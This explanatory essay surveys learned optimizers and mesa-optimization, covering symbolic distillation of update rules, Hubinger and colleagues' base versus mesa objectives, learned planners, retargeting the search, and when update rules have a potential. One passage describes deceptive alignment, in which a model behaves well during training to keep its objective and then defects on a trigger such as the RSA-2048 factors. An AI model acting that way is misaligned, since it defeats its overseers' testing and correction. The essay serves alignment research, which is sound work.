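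The MNIST optimizer differed here as well. Its memory could settle anywhere along a line of fixed points, and its learning rate depended on where it settled. It used lower rates for biases (constants added to a unit's input) than for other weights, and higher rates in later layers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this last finding is correlational. They suggest the optimizer might be responding to something else that varies with the layer, plausibly gradient size.

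The researchers also acknowledge that they do not fully understand how the mechanisms work together. The simple account of momentum, clipping and adaptation fitted least well on the largest and noisiest of their four tasks, and even that task was tiny by the standards of modern training. The study is strong evidence that a learned rule can be understood in part, but weaker evidence that the same tools would work on an optimizer like VeLO.

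### Turning a network into a formula

Another approach is to replace the network with an equation. In symbolic distillation, researchers first train an optimizer as a neural network, record its inputs and outputs, and then search for a formula that reproduces them. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, applied it to the 2016 LSTM design. They trained the LSTM on small digit classifiers, gave the search the 20 most recent gradients, and let it combine operations such as addition, powers and the S-shaped function tanh. One of the resulting formulas, slightly rearranged, is

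Δθₜ = −0.013 e^(−0.835 asinh t) · erf(sinh ∇ₜ + Σᵢ cᵢ tanh ∇ₜ₋ᵢ),

where the sum covers the 20 gradients and the cᵢ are fixed numbers. The sum works like momentum. The function erf always lies between −1 and 1, so it limits the size of each step, much as clipping does. The factor in front shrinks with time.

A reader can work out consequences of such a formula without running it. If t counts steps, no weight can move by more than 0.013 at the start, 0.0011 at step 10 or 0.00016 at step 100. An optimizer like this would barely change the weights late in a long run, which may be one reason the 2016 design stopped making progress in later tests.

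The formulas also allow comparisons between optimizers. The gradients used by momentum with a setting of 0.9 are nine steps old on average, compared with about 25 steps for the 2016 LSTM design. A smaller network that received Adam-style averages as inputs could be described by a formula just over a third as complex, so giving a network more hand-made inputs can make its learned part simpler.

It is less certain how closely the formulas match the networks. Zheng and colleagues tested their method by trying to recover known rules from the rules' outputs. They recovered gradient descent perfectly. The formula for momentum explained 97% of the variation in the steps, and the one for Adam explained 89%, with some spurious terms. The formula for their best learned optimizer explained 88%. Small errors in each step can add up over thousands of steps, so explaining the formula does not necessarily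 explain the network.

The search also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, studied an optimizer called OPEN, which takes 20 inputs for each weight. They didn't attempt to distill the recurrent version, because a formula that covered 20 past steps would have about 400 variables. For a version without memory, the search tended to settle on formulas that were almost constant. They also rated interpretability, though subjectively. They rated distilled formulas as only medium, because the many constants can obscure what a formula does, and gave the highest rating to rules that a language model had written as code, with an explanation.

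Researchers can also search for formulas directly instead of using a network. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026) reports that many rules found this way combined familiar parts, such as momentum and normalized gradients. But the rules differed considerably from problem to problem, and the paper recommends algebraic simplification to make them easier to analyze.

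### Optimizers that are easier to read by design

Learned optimizers still have a reputation for being opaque. According to *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025), they often rely on internal states that make their behavior hard to interpret. Some recent designs reduce the problem by limiting what the network controls.

In October 2026, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, presented an optimizer that builds each step from averages of past gradients. In its basic form it keeps six averages. The first holds only the newest gradient, and the others cover up to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 older ones. A network of 37,389 parameters chooses one coefficient for each average, and the step is

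Δθ = −(α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + ... + α₆S₆),

where the S are the averages and the α the coefficients. Up to 256 weights share the same six coefficients, so a person can print them at every step and see how much the optimizer relied on recent or old gradients.

This form also limits where the optimizer can go. An earlier learned optimizer drifted toward (0, 0) on the test function ½(x − y)². The gradient of this function always has equal and opposite components for x and y. If x and y share their coefficients, every step changes them by equal and opposite amounts, so x + y stays constant and the drift can't happen. Groups of weights with different coefficients have no such guarantee. The coefficients also show only what the optimizer did at each step, not why the network produced them.

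Choi and colleagues also used the external loss to compare update rules within a single run. They trained a small model for 32 steps with their learned optimizer, then continued from there once with the same optimizer and once with Adam. At step 32, the two rules weighted past gradients differently. After 500 steps, the training loss was 0.25 with the learned optimizer and 0.30 with Adam.

Celo separates the learning-rate schedule from the rest of the update rule. A small recurrent network outputs one number per step, which scales all the updates, so the schedule can be plotted directly. On unseen tasks, the plots show a warm-up, then repeated rises and gradual declines that adjust to the length of the run. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to reconstruct such a schedule from their network's memory.

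Experiments from outside can also give clues about an optimizer that wasn't built this way. *PyLO* (2025) describes adding a hand-written schedule to two existing learned optimizers, μLO and VeLO. μLO then trained stably for 150,000 steps instead of 65,000, while VeLO hardly improved. VeLO may have already learned to adjust its steps similarly, though the test can't show how.

### Where the rule leads

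The main objection to this is that someone can understand a rule's mechanisms and still not know where it will lead. Knowing that an optimizer used momentum, clipping and a schedule would have given no reason to expect the drift toward (0, 0). Even a complete formula may not help much. When Goldie and colleagues distilled two optimizers trained on simple video games into formulas, both formulas failed in new environments, producing results that weren't numbers.

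Defenders of the view can reply that nobody needs to predict where the optimizer will end up, because engineers can measure f once it gets there. This is a good answer for the broken formulas, whose failure is obvious from the results, and for an optimizer that stalls or moves uphill. A training run changes only numbers in a computer, so engineers can save the weights at intervals and go back if the loss rises.

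The reply works less well for the drift. Measuring f can't distinguish the point Adam reaches from the one the learned optimizer reaches, since the loss is zero at both. In a large network, two sets of weights with the same training loss may behave differently on new data. Users can also measure things such as the size of the weights or the loss on held-out data, but they have to think of them first. Adam, too, tends to reach some solutions rather than others when f has the same value at each. With a learned optimizer, though, this bias may come from an outer objective that the user has never seen. Choi and colleagues, for instance, trained their optimizer to reduce the loss on held-out data, while the gradients it receives come from the training loss. Whether such biases amount to a second, hidden function is a separate mathematical question.

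Measuring the objective f also requires having it as a function. Users of Celo or Adam have it, because the program can't compute a gradient without it. But a network that has learned to search for answers internally may compare its options by a standard that nobody has as a separate function.

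## The view that a learned optimizer inside a model hides its objective

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is trained to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. Engineers train an image classifier to make few errors, but the finished classifier doesn't usually search for anything. A chess program that compares possible moves does search, and it needs some standard for comparing them. Only the chess program is an optimizer in their sense. The definition concerns how a system works, so two systems can behave identically even if only one is an optimizer.

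When training produces a learned optimizer, there are two optimizers, each with its own objective. The training procedure is the base optimizer, and the score it optimizes is the base objective. The trained model is the mesa-optimizer, and the standard by which it compares options is the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, while the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that led to good scores. Once training ends, the base objective plays no further part, and only the mesa-objective determines what the model does.

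### Selection by output

Hubinger and colleagues summarize the relationship in two nested lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)],

where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the model's weights and π for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. In the first line, training looks for the weights whose policy scores highest on the base objective. In the second, the weights determine a mesa-objective, and the model finds the policy that scores highest on it. The base objective takes only the policy as input, so training never scores the mesa-objective directly. The formula assumes that the model finds the best policy for its objective, which a real network could do only approximately.

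They illustrate the consequences with an agent in a room with a button and a lamp. Only pressing the button turns on the lamp, after a ten-second delay. The base objective rewards light from the lamp. An agent whose objective is light will press the button as often as it can, and so will an agent whose only objective is to press the button.

| Term | Meaning | In the lamp example |
|---|---|---|
| Base objective | The score used in training | Light from the lamp |
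| Mesa-objective | The standard used in the model's own search | Light, button presses or a mixture |
| Behavioral objective | The objective that an observer would infer from the actions | Either one, since both fit |

A mixture shows why training can't settle the matter by score alone. Suppose that the mesa-objective is

w × (button presses) + (1 − w) × (times the lamp turns on),

with w somewhere between 0 and 1. During training, each press adds w directly and 1 − w through the lamp, which makes 1 in total whatever w is. The agent presses the button in every case, and the base score is the same in every case. Its derivative with respect to w is zero, so gradient descent gets no signal to change w. Now suppose that the button breaks and the agent must choose between it and a new wall switch that works. The button is worth w and the switch 1 − w. An agent with w = 0.3 uses the switch, while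 an agent with w = 0.7 goes on pressing a dead button.

In the training environment, the reward arrived ten seconds after each press, at the moment the lamp came on, so it must have come from the lamp. But a procedure that compares only the total scores of policies doesn't use this timing.

Something other than the score must then determine w. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger pointed to the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to favor some solutions over others that score equally well. One such bias might favor an agent that values pressing over one that values light, because the second agent has to work out that pressing leads to light. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training may favor such shortcuts in complicated environments because they leave more computation for planning. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a dislike of pain. A child who cared only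 about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) repeats the central point that the inner objective and the training loss only have to agree on the training data. It applies this to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including models that predict the next word, whereas the 2019 paper concentrated on agents that learn by trial and error.

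Testers can separate some objectives by changing the environment, for instance by disconnecting the button, but only if they think of the relevant change. The hardest case is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A model with an objective other than the intended one, and with enough information about its own training, might behave well during training to keep its objective from being changed. Hubinger illustrated the difficulty with RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. Such a model could behave well until it came across the factors, which are easy to check but which its testers could not produce, so more testing would not expose it.

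### A planner with a visible objective

One example in the 2019 paper is a system that plans using an objective people can still access. In *Universal Planning Networks*, Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots to reach a goal shown in an image. The network receives this image and one of the current scene, and outputs a sequence of actions.

An encoder first turns each image into a list of numbers, called its latent state. A forward model predicts how an action changes the latent state. The planner then starts with random actions, uses the forward model to predict where they lead, and computes

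L_plan = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted final state ẑ and the encoded goal. It changes the actions by gradient descent to reduce this distance, and repeats the procedure a fixed number of times. The programmers wrote the descent themselves. Training supplies the encoder and the forward model, and with them the distance that the planner minimizes.

A second loss drives the training. It measures how far the finished plan is from the actions of an expert:

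L_imitate = ‖a − a*‖²,

where a is the plan and a* the expert's actions. Training backpropagates this error through all the planning steps to adjust the encoder and the forward model. *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019), which extends the method, describes the outcome as a learned distance with which gradient-based planning leads to the desired actions.

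A version with single numbers shows how the two losses interact. Let the present state be 0 and the encoded goal 3, and let the forward model predict that an action a moves the state by 2a. The planning loss is then (2a − 3)². Starting from a = 0 with a step size of 0.1, two planning steps change the action to 1.2 and then to 1.44. If the expert's action was 1, the imitation loss is about 0.19. Training could reduce this loss by changing the encoder to map the goal image to 2. Two planning steps would then end at 0.96, and the imitation loss would almost disappear. The imitation loss measures only how close the planned action is to the expert's, not whether 2 describes the goal better than 3.

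The learned distance was still useful. On a task where a robot arm had to reach new goals among new obstacles, a network trained on 20,000 demonstrations succeeded 38.1% of the time with 40 planning steps. With 160 steps and no retraining, it succeeded 64.44% of the time, compared with 73.12% for the expert. The size of the improvement from longer descent indicates that a smaller distance was related to a better plan.

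Srinivas and colleagues also computed the distance for 150 final positions of the arm and colored the scene to show the results. By this measure, some nearby places below the arm were farther away than some physically more distant places above it, which suggests that the distance accounted for the obstacles. They then used learned distances as rewards for other robots. A distance learned from arms with three and four links helped train an arm with five, and one learned from a simple moving point helped train a four-legged robot to walk around obstacles.

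As with a learned energy, people couldn't read this objective like a formula, but they could evaluate it on new images, plot it and give it to another optimizer.

### When the network learns to plan by itself

Hubinger and colleagues ask what would happen if training also produced the planning steps. They conclude that a sufficiently flexible network could learn the whole planner, including its internal optimization, because recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms.

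The single-number planner shows what would disappear. With an encoded goal z, its planning loss is (2a − z)², and the descent step simplifies to

a ← 0.2a + 0.4z.

For every goal, a recurrent network with the weights 0.2 and 0.4 would make the same plans, but it would have no separate forward model and no separate distance calculation that an engineer could apply to other plans, map across a room or use as a reward. Engineers can recover the distance here with algebra, as they could for 0.8θ + 0.6, but in a large network they would first have to identify which computations amount to planning.

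The learned optimizer in Andrychowicz et al. (2016) supports only part of this step, because it received its gradients from outside the network. A network that planned by itself would have to produce this information internally, from an objective it had also learned.

For comparison with their planning network, Srinivas and colleagues trained a recurrent network without a built-in planner to imitate the same demonstrations. It needed more data but, with enough, performed almost as well. It had no planning loss to evaluate and no planning steps to extend. New agents trained with distances between its internal image features as a reward failed to learn the task. The comparison shows that two systems can perform about equally well when only one of them has an objective that people can extract and use. It does not confirm that the recurrent network had a hidden objective, because nobody established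 that it searched at all.

If a planner were entirely learned, engineers would have to answer Mikulik's question: "which weights of your enormous LSTM-based mesa-optimiser represent the objective?" Finding those weights might not be enough. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan described a badly written maze-solving program. A variable called "my_utility" holds the length of the path, and a function called "my_maximizer" minimizes whatever it receives. The program finds the shortest path, although its labels suggest that it looks for the longest. Hubinger agreed that an interpretability tool that revealed the labels but not the workings would mislead its users. To know what a system pursues, users would need to find both the quantity it computes and what the search does with it.

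### Building in the search and training the objective separately

Hubinger and colleagues discuss hard-coded optimization as a remedy, in which programmers write the search and training supplies only the objective. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is partly built this way, with a hand-written tree search guided by a trained network. If a model already has a strong search procedure, learning another one inside the network would improve its performance less.

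Engineers can also train one network to predict the base objective and let the hand-written search maximize its predictions. This network has to predict accurately, even when a wrong prediction would still lead to good actions. The search in Universal Planning Networks is also hand-written, but the distance doesn't meet this condition because training evaluates it only by the resulting plans, as the change from 3 to 2 illustrated.

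Direct training would help a network link reward to the lamp rather than the button. Suppose the network must predict the reward at each moment from only what is visible then. If it predicted a reward at each button press, it would be wrong at the press and again ten seconds later, when the lamp came on. These errors would push it toward predicting reward from the lamp. A network with a memory might instead learn to predict a reward ten seconds after each press, which would be as accurate as using the lamp until the button broke.

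Another example from the 2019 paper shows the limit of the remedy. An agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reached a door" and "reached something red" give the same reward throughout training, so a network trained to predict the reward could learn either one. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the two predictions differ, and the hand-written search will competently pursue whichever one the network learned. Hubinger and colleagues say that a learned model of the base objective remains underdetermined outside the training distribution, the range of situations that training covered.

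With an explicit objective, engineers can at least check it before they let the agent act. They could show the reward network a blue door and a red box and compare the two scores, but they would have to think of testing that case. Mikulik also required that no further search develop inside the learned parts. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter estimated that AlphaZero without its tree search plays at about the level of an International Master, and suspected that its network already does some searching of its own.

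### Why training might produce a search

None of this matters much if training rarely produces internal search. Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons to expect it, the first of which concerns varied tasks. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend them on ready-made responses, which it must divide among the situations, or on a search procedure that works in all of them. If a search worth x bits in each situation costs f(x) bits to develop, each situation receives

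(P − f(x))/N + x.

If P = 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits of training, putting all of P into search gives 20 bits per situation, regardless of how many situations there are. Ready-made responses give 100 bits per situation when there are ten situations, but only 10 when there are 100. The two are equal at 50 situations, and beyond that search gives more.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It treats every situation as completely new, whereas a good habit in chess or driving is useful in many situations. It also assumes that the effort needed to develop a search hardly depends on the environment. Hubinger and colleagues also published the paper as a series of forum posts, where one reader objected that this second assumption is false. Some problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have a particular structure, so an efficient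 search has to contain knowledge of its environment. Someone replied that the effort does depend somewhat on the environment, but varies less than the amount of search that different environments require.

Their second reason is compression. Training tends to favor simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behavior. To get through one maze with 1,000 forks, a model could store 1,000 turns. A procedure for finding a path through any maze has the same length however large the maze is, so it would be shorter than that list, though longer than the list for a maze with five forks. If training favors the shorter description strongly enough, it could produce a general maze solver even from a single long maze.

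Other features of training make a learned search less likely. A search takes time to run, so a penalty on running time favors stored responses. Gradient descent also improves a network through small changes, and a partly built search algorithm may not improve performance at all. Hubinger and colleagues therefore say that training can reach a search only if performance improves more or less steadily along the way. This is easier in a network with memory, which can store intermediate results and continue its computation over several steps.

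Readers of the forum version also questioned whether a learned search would work well in new situations. It would have to identify the available actions, predict their consequences and value those consequences correctly. AlphaZero's search generalizes partly because its programmers gave it the exact rules of the game. The systems that mastered the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft had no built-in search, which suggests that a large collection of learned habits may be enough.

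Another reader replied with a game for which habits look useless. In each of ten turns, a player adds A or B to a string of text, and a scrambling function called SHA-256 then replaces the string with a new one. The first player wins if the final string, written in binary, starts with a 1. There are 1,024 sequences of moves, and no known rule of thumb identifies the winning ones. The defender of habits accepted the example but limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, which they could not define. The exchange did not settle how closely the tasks used to train AI systems resemble this game.

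### The missing definition

In 2019, the case for hidden objectives rested on arguments of this kind, and no one had shown a trained network to be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues chose this approach because they expected the phenomenon mainly in more advanced systems and thought that producing it at the time would have required an artificial setup. They called their work "still only speculative." When Filan asked in the 2021 interview how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger answered, "I have no idea," and guessed that most were not. Researchers have since looked inside some trained networks for signs of search.

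Such a check needs a test for what counts as an optimizer, but the paper says "there is no general and precise definition" of the term, and gives this as one reason it would be hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer. Its own definition requires an internal search and a represented objective, but doesn't specify how many options a system must compare or what it takes for a network to represent a function. The planner that has shrunk to 0.2a + 0.4z is hard to classify because it takes the same steps as gradient descent on a distance but never computes that distance.

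The word "optimizer" also has more than one meaning. Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, separated systems that solve an optimization problem from systems that steer their surroundings. A program that finds the best solution to a set of equations is the first kind, and it need not affect anything outside the computer. A simple agent that stores a value for each action in a table can be the second kind without running any search. Skalse, a co-author of the 2019 paper, warned that arguments about AI risk sometimes shift from one meaning to the other. *Selection vs Control*, an essay written in response to the paper, argues that the paper's definition covers only selection, in which a system compares options, and leaves out control. A thermostat, for example, exercises control by keeping a room near a set temperature without comparing possible plans.

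The gap in the definition affects some parts of the case more than others. Mikulik's question about the weights assumes there is an objective somewhere in the network to find. The lamp example does not need that assumption, because two agents made entirely of habits could also behave alike while the button works and differently once it breaks, and their training scores would not reveal the difference. Mikulik later took a similar position, and was "happy to drop" the claim that trained agents are optimizers but kept the claim that their goals generally differ from the reward, however researchers end up describing those goals.

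## The view that there may be no separate objective to find

Some researchers doubt that trained networks generally contain an objective, even when the networks reliably steer toward an outcome. On this view, a network's "objective" may only be an observer's summary of its behavior, or a fact about how people trained it. No part of the network would then be the objective, so researchers would have nothing to read out or replace.

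### Two kinds of program

One argument for this view comes from an online discussion of in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one layer of a simplified version of the transformer, the network behind most language models, can compute the same thing as one step of gradient descent on a regression loss. Some readers took this as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. A commenter objected that the usual definition requires an objective represented inside the system, and that these transformers have none.

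The commenter distinguished programs that work out the derivative of any function they receive from programs that compute one fixed function g, which happens to be the derivative of something. A program of the first kind could estimate the slope of f at θ from two nearby points:

slope ≈ (f(θ + 0.001) − f(θ − 0.001)) / 0.002.

A program of the second kind might contain only the line g(θ) = 2(θ − 3). If f(θ) = (θ − 3)² and the step size is 0.1, both programs move θ from 0 to 0.6 and then to 1.08, so nobody could tell them apart by watching how θ changes.

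If f becomes |θ − 3|, the distance from 3, its slope is −1 below 3 and 1 above it, so the first program moves by 0.1 at each step and reaches 3 after 30 steps. The second program doesn't take a function as input, so it still moves to 0.6 and then to 1.08.

Both programs approach 3 because the two functions have the same lowest point. With the targets 1, 2 and 9, the lowest points differ. The average squared distance is lowest at the mean, 4, and the average absolute distance is lowest at the median, 2. After a switch from squared to absolute distance, the first program would approach 2. A program that contained only 2(θ − 4) would still approach 4, where the average absolute distance is 3.33, compared with 2.67 at the median.

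The commenter put the transformers in the second group. They carry out "gradient descent on squared error" as one fixed procedure, and nobody could make them minimize absolute error instead. Someone could probably build a similar layer for absolute error, but that layer's function would be just as fixed.

Without a test of this kind, the claim that a program optimizes something is empty, like the claim that the bottle cap scores perfectly at behaving like a bottle cap. A program that always prints 7 perfectly maximizes a function that scores 7 as 1 and every other output as 0. We can't use this function to predict anything new, because we have to know the program's outputs before we can write it. Changing the function to reward 8 also wouldn't change what the program prints.

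Testing whether a system is retargetable rules out such cases. The 2016 LSTM passes the test on functions similar to those it trained on, because the gradient of the user's loss is one of its inputs. The single-number planner that reduces to 0.2a + 0.4z passes in part, because it accepts any goal z but can't switch from squared distance to another measure.

A system can pass the test and still be harmless. Ordinary gradient descent, for example, is an optimizer, but it isn't directed at any outcome in the real world. Another participant in the discussion argued that most functions are perfectly safe to optimize, and that the danger comes from objectives that depend on real-world consequences. That is a reason to care more about some optimizers than others, but it doesn't help decide what counts as an optimizer.

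### How much has to be replaceable

One participant accepted that an optimizer should be retargetable but asked how easy retargeting has to be. A transformer might have three built-in objectives that a prompt could switch between, or the switch might require changing one parameter instead. With enough changes, the result is a new network rather than the old one with a new objective. The participant suspected that there is no clear cutoff, as with many terms in the field.

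The numbers 1, 2 and 9 are enough to show several degrees of retargetability.

| What someone can replace | What the program does | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows the fixed slope 2(θ − 4) | 4 |
| The list of numbers | Minimizes the average squared distance from any list | The mean of the list |
| The list and one setting | Minimizes the average squared, average absolute or largest distance | 4, 2 or 5 for this list, depending on the setting |
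| The whole function | Estimates the slope of any f it receives | A low point of f, if the slope leads there |

Editing even a program in the first row can change where it settles. The line 0.8θ + 0.6 settles at 3, and replacing 0.6 with 1 makes it settle at 5. This edit changes only one number, but whoever makes it must know which number to change and what to change it to. At the other extreme, someone who can change every weight can turn a network into any other network of the same design, so being retargetable in that sense doesn't distinguish one network from another.

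It is probably more useful to ask how small a change would retarget the network, and how well someone can predict its effect. The answer depends partly on what researchers know. A network that nobody can retarget today may become easy to retarget once someone finds which weights to change, even though the network itself is the same.

### Skills that don't divide into a goal and an ability

Many arguments about AI risk assume that a system has an objective and a separate general intelligence that can pursue any objective. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, doubted this picture in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. Shah said that training gives a network rules of thumb that tend to go together with high reward, and that the network applies these rather than working out which action would bring the most reward.

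Shah accepted that networks might optimize internally. He put the chance that the first human-level AI would be a mesa-optimizer at about 70%, if it arrived within two decades using roughly the techniques of the time. But he expected a "mishmash" of heuristics that, like a person, nobody could divide into objectives and intelligence. When the interviewers asked why this would make AI safer, he answered, "I don't know that it does," though the view made him less confident in the original arguments for risk.

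A reader made the same argument in the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of one part of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues. A trained system might have broad abilities that carry over to new situations without having a single objective in those situations. The reader's example was a person who first wants a family and later decides that a life of public service is more fulfilling. It is hard to say which was the person's objective all along.

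The mesa-objective of the agent with the lamp gave weight w to button presses and 1 − w to light. Suppose the button no longer works, and an agent made of habits uses the new switch in a room with white walls but presses the broken button in a room with gray walls. The first choice requires w to be below one half and the second requires it to be above one half, so no value of w fits both. An objective with an extra term for wall color would fit, but someone can always add terms until a function fits, as with the program that prints 7.

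A second reader replied that messiness may be avoidable. If a system with two cleanly separated parts works about as well as a tangled one, developers could use transparency tools and verification to force the separation during training. The first reader suspected that tangled systems would be more efficient, mostly because people and animals are tangled, but was unsure, since developers might well build something easier to interpret than what evolution built. The two readers also discussed whether a messy system would be safer. The second worried about a system that changes its objective on its own, and about how anyone would know that it would keep following norms. The first agreed that such systems could be even more dangerous than those described in the 2019 paper.

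*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a 2022 training program for alignment researchers, gives a more mechanical reason to expect heuristics. A tree search repeats the same operation many times. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so it would need a separate copy of the search step in each layer. With n layers it could take only about n steps, and the essay argues that heuristics would make better use of the space. It compares the result to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to work through many lines of play but has good instincts from years of doing so.

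The essay makes testable predictions. It predicts that a network trained on small versions of the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, won't rediscover either of the standard exact algorithms. It also predicts that a language model will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, although one search algorithm could handle both games.

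A commenter thought the knapsack prediction would depend on size, and that a network with more layers than the weight limit would probably learn the exact algorithm. Another pointed to an experiment in which a 12-layer transformer, given a few examples in its prompt, predicted about as well as a small network trained with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. This second commenter saw the result as evidence that the transformer does something close to gradient descent. But 12 layers can't carry out 5,000 steps in sequence, so the transformer must have reached similar answers in fewer steps, which fits the grandmaster comparison at least as well.

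### Steering without search

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* also points out that a controller, which steers without comparing options, needn't represent what it is good at achieving. An observer therefore has to infer an objective, and there may be no correct one. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on below 20 and off above it. Minimizing the squared distance from 20 and minimizing the absolute distance both describe this behavior well, and nothing in the device favors one description over the other.

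Demski later divided trained networks in the same way, into mesa-searchers, which compare options internally, and mesa-controllers, which steer without doing so. Demski at first found mesa-controllers less worrying, because a controller such as a thermostat doesn't plan with a model of the world, but became less sure after considering networks that learn a new task while their weights stay fixed.

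In the standard experiment, a network tries several slot machines with unknown payouts and then settles on the best one. One skeptic noted that a network would look similar if it simply chose, nine times out of ten, the machine that had paid most over the last ten turns, and otherwise chose at random. Others answered that networks trained on such tasks keep something closer to a full statistical estimate for each machine. In either case, the network adapts to machines it has never encountered without having to imagine several plans and compare them.

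A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post about these experiments, questioned whether the distinction between search and control matters much. Parts that only do control might add up to a good approximation of search, just as simple linear estimates can come close to answers that would otherwise require calculus. If so, proving that a network doesn't search would not show that its abilities are limited, and a penalty on running time, which discourages search, would not eliminate a capable controller, because the controller spends no time searching.

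### Answers worked out in advance

Alignment researchers make a related distinction between direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer uses the objective to improve or compare candidate answers for each new problem. An amortized optimizer does most of its work in advance. It trains on many problems paired with good answers and learns a function that maps a problem directly to an answer.

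Suppose engineers train a network on thousands of short lists, each paired with the number that has the lowest average squared distance from the list. The network will probably learn to output the mean. For the list 1, 2, 9, it outputs 4 immediately. Gradient descent from 0 with a step size of 0.1 reaches only 1.44 after two steps and 3.95 after 20. The amortized network is faster, but more time doesn't improve its answer. If the engineers switch to absolute distance, the direct optimizer can start moving toward 2 immediately, while the network keeps answering 4 until they retrain it.

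The engineers used the squared distance to prepare the training answers, but the finished network only has to average numbers, so it may not store the squared distance anywhere. The training code shows what kind of answer training rewarded, but not what the network will do on lists unlike any in its training.

AlphaZero combines the two. Its tree search compares moves directly, and its designers trained a neural network to predict which moves the search would prefer. The network therefore holds a compressed record of earlier searches, much as the grandmaster's instincts do.

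### Retargeting the search

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth made a proposal, called retargeting the search, that rests on the opposite expectation. Researchers would use interpretability tools to find the search process inside a trained model, the place where it receives its target, and the model's internal representation of what people want it to do. They would then connect this representation to the search as its new target. The proposal works only if the model contains a search with a replaceable target, and both Shah and *Clarifying mesa-optimization* express doubt that it would.

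A model that solves varied problems might plausibly learn a general search that accepts different targets, because it could then use the same search for many subgoals. A person planning a trip, for example, uses much the same planning ability to get a ticket, reach the station and find a hotel.

Retargeting a search that accepts subgoals may not redirect the whole system. Critics described a system that breaks a task into subgoals, passes each one to a standard route-finding routine and acts on the result. Someone who found the routine could change the destination from "the station" to "the library", but this would divert only one trip. The next subgoal would still come from the rest of the system, which may be a messy collection of heuristics. Retargeting would work much better if the whole system were one search with one final goal.

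Another objection was that search is slow compared with heuristics, and that training will favor speed. This objection is much weaker now that companies train models to reason at length before they answer. Defenders of the proposal add that the search they have in mind uses a problem's constraints to narrow down the options, which takes far less computation than trying them one by one. Some critics prefer methods that don't depend on finding a target. In debate, for example, two models argue in front of a judge, and one could point out that its opponent is representing something dangerous. Even partial insight into the opponent would be useful there, while replacing a target requires knowing exactly where it is.

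*Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), from the Berkeley research organization FAR.AI, describes a long-term plan to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals and retarget them to new ones. Its test case is a recurrent network of 1.28 million parameters that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The network solves more levels when it has more time to compute, as a direct optimizer would. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered the network and found mechanisms similar to parts of a classic search algorithm. Their later slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, present it as a "mesa-optimizer model organism", a simple case for studying mesa-optimizers.

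The network is good evidence that training can produce something like search. It is weaker evidence for a separate objective, because every level has the same goal and only the layout changes. Solving a new level is like accepting a new list of numbers. If researchers could make the network keep boxes off the marked squares with a small change they had worked out beforehand, that would be closer to replacing the function.

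## Whether a learned update rule minimizes any function at all

Gradient descent always moves down the slope of one function, but training doesn't guarantee that a learned rule's steps go down the slope of any function, so there may be no objective to find. For rules without memory, there is a precise mathematical test of whether such a function exists.

### When steps follow a gradient

Suppose that a rule's step u(θ) depends only on the current candidate θ. The steps at all possible candidates then form a field, like the arrows on a wind map. A potential is a function whose gradient equals the field. Because descent goes downhill, it is convenient to put in a minus sign and look for a function V with

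u(θ) = −∇V(θ).

If V exists, the rule is gradient descent on V, whether or not anyone intended it.

When the candidate is a single number, every continuous rule has a potential. For example, the rule 0.8θ + 0.6 changes θ by −0.2(θ − 3), which is minus the gradient of 0.1(θ − 3)². With two or more numbers, a potential may not exist. For example, the arrows of the field (−y, x) circle the origin. If this field had a potential V, following the arrows around a circle would steadily decrease V yet return it to its starting value, which is impossible.

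A smooth field on the whole space is the gradient of some function exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric at every point. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each component of the step changes when each number in the candidate changes. For a candidate with two numbers, x and y, symmetry means that y affects the first component of the step as much as x affects the second. In the field (−y, x), these effects are −1 and 1, so the field is not the gradient of any function.

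A gradient always passes the test because the two effects are the same second derivative of V, taken in different orders. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric, adding up the steps along a straight line from the origin gives V, and symmetry ensures that any other route gives the same total. This requires the field to be defined everywhere. If we divide (−y, x) by x² + y², the Jacobian becomes symmetric everywhere except at the origin, where the field is undefined, but the arrows still circle the origin, so the field is not the gradient of any function.

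### Image denoisers that follow no gradient

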